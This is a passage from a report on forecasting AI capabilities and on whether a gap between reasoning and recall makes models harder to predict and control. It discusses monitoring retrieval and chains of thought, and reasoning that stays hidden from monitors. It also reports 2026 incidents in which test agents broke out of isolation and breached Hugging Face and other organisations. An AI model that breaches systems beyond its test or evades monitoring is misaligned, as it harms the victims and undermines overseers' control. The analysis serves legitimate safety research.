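| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
| 32B | 19 | | |

A test of 44 prompts is very small, and choosing the worst case for each model makes the errors look larger than usual. In a separate analysis with 5,000 test prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the average forecast was too high for four of five other measures, such as the length or toxicity of a text, perhaps because some measures have an upper limit that the line runs past. So a developer can't correct the method just by adding a margin to every forecast.

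The errors showed no consistent trend with model size in either family. Larger models usually know more facts, so this result gives no sign that better recall makes rare failures easier to forecast. It is only weak evidence about the gap between reasoning and recall, because larger models usually reason better too, and the first word of a reply depends little on either ability. Failures that take several steps of reasoning would make a better test.

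Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures follow the line used for the forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3 in the smallest Qwen model. They haven't tested the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with data from real use, which would make a developer less dependent on an accurate forecast before release.

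### Why such models might be easier to control

A model that remembers few facts could be easier to control, because it has to look up what it needs for a task in a search tool, a database or another model, usually as text that people can read. A developer can record what it looks up and restrict what it can reach. The record shows what information the model is working with, and it is hard to fake because the model needs the real documents to do the task. A model that remembers more facts can use the same information without leaving a record.

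O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave sensitive biology material out of a model's training and give the model access to a database on the subject only when it is working for trusted users. Legitimate researchers would still have a useful tool, while other users would get a model without this material.

This works only if the provider runs the model, because anyone who downloads a three-billion-parameter model can connect it to whatever database they like. The model also has to look things up instead of guessing, since an invented fact leaves no record of a search. Even the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience usually guessed.

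Better reasoning also makes the record of what a model reads less informative. A weak reasoner needs a document that states the dangerous conclusion, which a reviewer can spot, but a strong reasoner may reach the same conclusion from five papers, none of which would worry a reviewer. Weak recall therefore makes a model easier to watch only if the reviewer can tell how the model is using the documents.

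The chain of thought could show this. Ansari lists monitoring it among twenty ways to govern models in use, although two raters differed by one step on a four-point scale about how ready it is. OpenAI reports that its models' chains of thought have become less informative. Some of a model's reasoning may also never appear in its chain of thought. Treutlein and colleagues' model identified City 50337 without writing out any reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled more facts after pages of meaningless filler. If chains of thought become less useful to reviewers, limits on what a model can look up will matter more, because they still work when nobody can follow the model's reasoning.

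No incident of 2026 separates the effect of the gap between reasoning and recall from other causes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. Both cases involved capable models and failures of isolation, and a model with better or worse recall might have done the same.

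## Writing and scoring the forecast

Two people who disagree about whether strong reasoners are "harder to predict and control" could both claim that the same events proved them right. A forecast that can turn out wrong needs a date, a named test, fixed conditions for running it, and a rule for what happens if somebody corrects or retires the test.

### Three sample questions

The questions below cover prediction, jumps and control, in that order. The first two measure the gap between a model's reasoning and recall by comparing the share of other models it beats on each. The recall score is accuracy on AA-Omniscience, and the reasoning score comes from the 2027 AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions. If half the models solve more than 95% of the competition problems, the forecaster switches to a harder test they named in advance.

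1. Take the open models released between January and June 2027, and pair each one that has a gap above 30 points with one of similar overall strength that has a gap below 10. On 31 December 2027, will the average forecast error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, be larger for the models with large gaps? The forecaster publishes the forecasting formula before January. Every model gets the problem set for the second quarter of 2027, one attempt per problem, 64,000 tokens of thinking and no tools. If the maintainers correct a problem, the corrected version counts for every model. If they retire the test, the last complete set counts. With fewer than 20 pairs, the question is void.

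2. Take the 20 strongest models released in 2027 that the ARC Prize Foundation has tested on ARC-AGI-3 by 31 December, and split them into the ten with the larger gaps and the ten with the smaller ones. Will the biggest jump come from the group with the larger gaps? A jump here is a model's lead, in months, over a line fitted to the log-odds of the record scores of 2026. Only the Standard harness counts, because the choice of harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. If the foundation corrects its puzzles, its corrected scores count. If it retires the test or the record passes 95%, the question closes that day with the models tested so far.

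3. In the first published test of the matter, will reasoning training on mathematics and code restore at least a quarter of what data filtering removed from a model's score on WMDP-Bio? If the filtered model scores 30% and its unfiltered twin 50%, the training would have to bring it to 35%. The models get no tools or documents, and they take the version of the test that leaves out questions answerable from the options alone. If somebody corrects the questions, all the models take the corrected version, and if somebody withdraws the test, the last public version counts. If nobody has published a result by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

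If the gap makes no difference, the chance of a yes to each of the first two questions is about 50%, so a forecaster who says 75% is predicting that the gap has an effect. The question about filtering has no such baseline. It also covers only safeguards that rely on a model's ignorance, so a forecaster who cares about foresight would add a question about whether a company had its protections ready in time.

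### Wording that has caused trouble

A question about company thresholds needs to name who will judge the answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR could therefore answer "Will Anthropic's next model cross the threshold?" differently. Outsiders may be unable to settle the disagreement, since Anthropic could redact the review.

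A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, had other problems. It asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories in April, so a question about it could not be answered. Epoch AI changed the result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The result on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, came from a model tested on only five of them, and some people had forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82. The organisers updated the starting scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some people reasoned from a score of 55% on a coding test and others from 72%.

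Readers can also misunderstand what a forecast refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and surveys experts, revised its launch report after an error about a question that asked people to predict other people's judgement, according to a comment below its *Introducing LEAP*. The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, hadn't made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specifies that the dates are now based on development going as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the dates more informative about the technology, but harder to score if companies pause.

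### How earlier forecasts fared

Broad panels of experts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

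The forecast error was less serious than it sounds. A comment on the article points out that the set had only 15 problems, so the forecast was about two correct answers and the result was five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With 15 problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

The panel's forecast of time horizons errs in the same direction. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) expected 3.5. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the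 survey was running. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is close to METR's figure for the whole period since 2019 but much longer than its figure of 89 days since 2024, though both figures are for the 50% horizon. The experts seem to have extrapolated the older, slower trend.

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey did better. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. This table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results, and adds the panel's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast. A positive error means models did better than forecast.

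| Test | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% | at least 33% | at least +1.12 |

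The smallest and largest errors in the table are both on reasoning tests, with the smallest on the purest one. Nothing in the table measures recall. The closest comparison is an earlier study by the institute, in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on both MATH and the more knowledge-heavy MMLU, so underestimates aren't limited to reasoning. The survey's respondents also expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

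Some forecasts about reasoning have been far too high. *2025 in AI predictions* records one person's forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. Specialists have also made forecasts that were too low. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher describes Claude Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 each beating his expectations. People who write about their surprise are a biased sample, though, because few people publish a post when a model performs as they expected.

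The AI Futures Project has graded its own work in the most detail. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research. A scenario that specific will almost certainly get details wrong, so it is fairer to grade its overall pace. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

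AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central trajectory, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory it had published, because the published graph contained an error.

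In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of that rise may have come from no longer grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. After that, the scenario began to look too slow instead of too fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's November report on Anthropic implies a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. The new estimate rests on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see, so it could change again. If it holds, correcting the group's forecast for optimism in February would have made it less accurate by November.

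Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, seem to be becoming more cautious. In February 2025, the median answer to the site's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027. It had moved earlier, to April 2027, by August, but was back at October 2027 two months later. By late July 2026 it was August 2028.

But the median moves later whenever time passes without the event. In August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance that such a system would arrive by 9 January 2026, and none did. If you remove the part of the August 2025 distribution that had passed by July 2026 and interpolate between the published quartiles, the new median falls in mid-2029. The interpolation is crude, but it suggests that forecasters hadn't lost confidence in rapid progress. Over the nine months to July 2026, the median for a stronger "general AI system" moved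 eight months earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032.

The wording may also have made the weaker date later. One of its four conditions is a demanding Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest condition because it is the only one with an opponent. A model could meet the other three conditions years before it passes the Turing test, or before anyone runs the test.

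### The Brier score

The Brier score, used earlier to grade multiple-choice answers, also works for forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given for question i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of questions. A score of 0 is perfect, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and saying 100% gives 0.30.

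The AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of several risks in 2025. OpenAI raised its ratings of all three risks that remained in its rules.

| Would the rating rise? | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.60 | 1 | 0.160 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.30 | 1 | 0.490 |
| Model autonomy | 0.65 | 1 | 0.123 |

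The average score is 0.258, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, because one bad miss on weapons outweighs two fairly good forecasts. The persuasion question, with a forecast of 0.40, wasn't scored because OpenAI removed the category. If it had counted as a no, the average would have been 0.233, slightly better than saying 50%. The forecasters should have set a rule for retired questions at the start, since that rule determines whether their average beats the baseline.

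Three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. Lu (2025) used 464 Metaculus questions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. The best language models' Brier scores looked better than the human crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of experts.

### A direct test

All the benchmark surveys above concern the best score that any model will reach, so they can't show whether errors grow with a model's gap between reasoning and recall. That takes forecasts of many individual models, which researchers could get from the back-test described earlier. They would then fit the size of each error, in log-odds, to

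error = a + b · gap + c · strength + d · distance

Distance is how far the model lies outside the earlier data, for example its training computation divided by the highest of any model in the fit. If b is clearly above zero, models with larger gaps are harder to predict even at the same strength and distance.

These six models are invented. Each pair shares a release date and an overall strength.

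| Model | Released | Strength | Gap | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early 2025 | 40% | 5 points | 0.20 |
| B | Early 2025 | 40% | 25 points | 0.25 |
| C | Late 2025 | 55% | 20 points | 0.45 |
| D | Late 2025 | 55% | 40 points | 0.40 |
| E | Mid-2026 | 70% | 35 points | 0.70 |
| F | Mid-2026 | 70% | 55 points | 0.75 |

Models with larger gaps tend to have larger errors, but nearly all of this apparent effect comes from release date, because newer models are stronger reasoners and also lie further outside the range of the earlier data. The three models with the largest gaps have an average error of 0.62, compared with 0.30 for the other three, and the correlation between gap and error is 0.79. This doesn't prove that strong reasoners are harder to predict, because within the pairs, the model with the larger gap has an error only 0.02 higher on average.

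In real models, gap, strength and distance rise together so closely that the formula may not be able to separate their effects. The best remedy is to compare the same pretrained model before and after reasoning training, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Both versions started with the same pretraining and facts, so those can't explain a difference in forecast error.

Large forecast errors could still have two explanations other than the gap between reasoning and recall. First, reasoning training makes a model stronger overall as well as widening its gap, so researchers also need a comparison model that is as strong as the trained version but has a small gap. Second, forecasters had no earlier reasoning models to learn from when the first ones appeared. Large errors in 2024 might only show that reasoning training was new, so model pairs from 2026 onwards are better evidence than the first ones.

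The number of pairs matters too. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference d between the errors, researchers need about

pairs = (2.8 · s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If s is 0.4 and the true difference is 0.15, that comes to 56 pairs. With ten pairs, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.35 or more.

AI systems could make the hundreds of forecasts that this requires. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that developers can give AI systems snapshots of past data and rerun old questions. This works here only if the forecasting model's training text ends before the release it is forecasting. Otherwise, the model may remember how well R1 did.

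They may also be worse at conditional questions, such as how much a score will rise if a developer adds reasoning training. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### Observations that should raise or lower the forecast

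An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if true / chance if false)

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3, that a large gap makes models harder to predict. If they then see a result three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. If the result was equally likely either way, the forecast stays at 40%, even if the result was dramatic.

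METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters in advance how particular results would change their estimates. The median probability of a threefold acceleration would have risen to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. Beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would hardly have changed their estimates, because many already expected it by 2027. Another record in competition mathematics is uninformative for the same reason. A break-in by a very capable model is also uninformative, unless a comparable model with a smaller gap had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

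| Evidence to watch | Raise the forecast if | Lower the forecast if |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model before and after reasoning training | The trained version's errors stay larger in pairs from 2026 onwards | The errors are about equal once forecasters have earlier reasoning models to learn from |
| Forecasts that use separate numbers for reasoning and recall | They still miss by more for models with large gaps | They work as well for those models as for their peers |
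| Direction of the errors | Forecasts miss widely in both directions | Forecasts are all too low by a similar amount, which a time trend can correct |
| Sampling before reasoning training | Models learn to solve problems that thousands of attempts had never solved | Nearly all the new successes had already appeared occasionally |
| Subjects left out of reasoning training | Scores in several of them jump at once | Scores there barely move, or move gradually |
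| Models with filtered training text | Reasoning training restores the missing knowledge without tools | They stay near chance after reasoning training |
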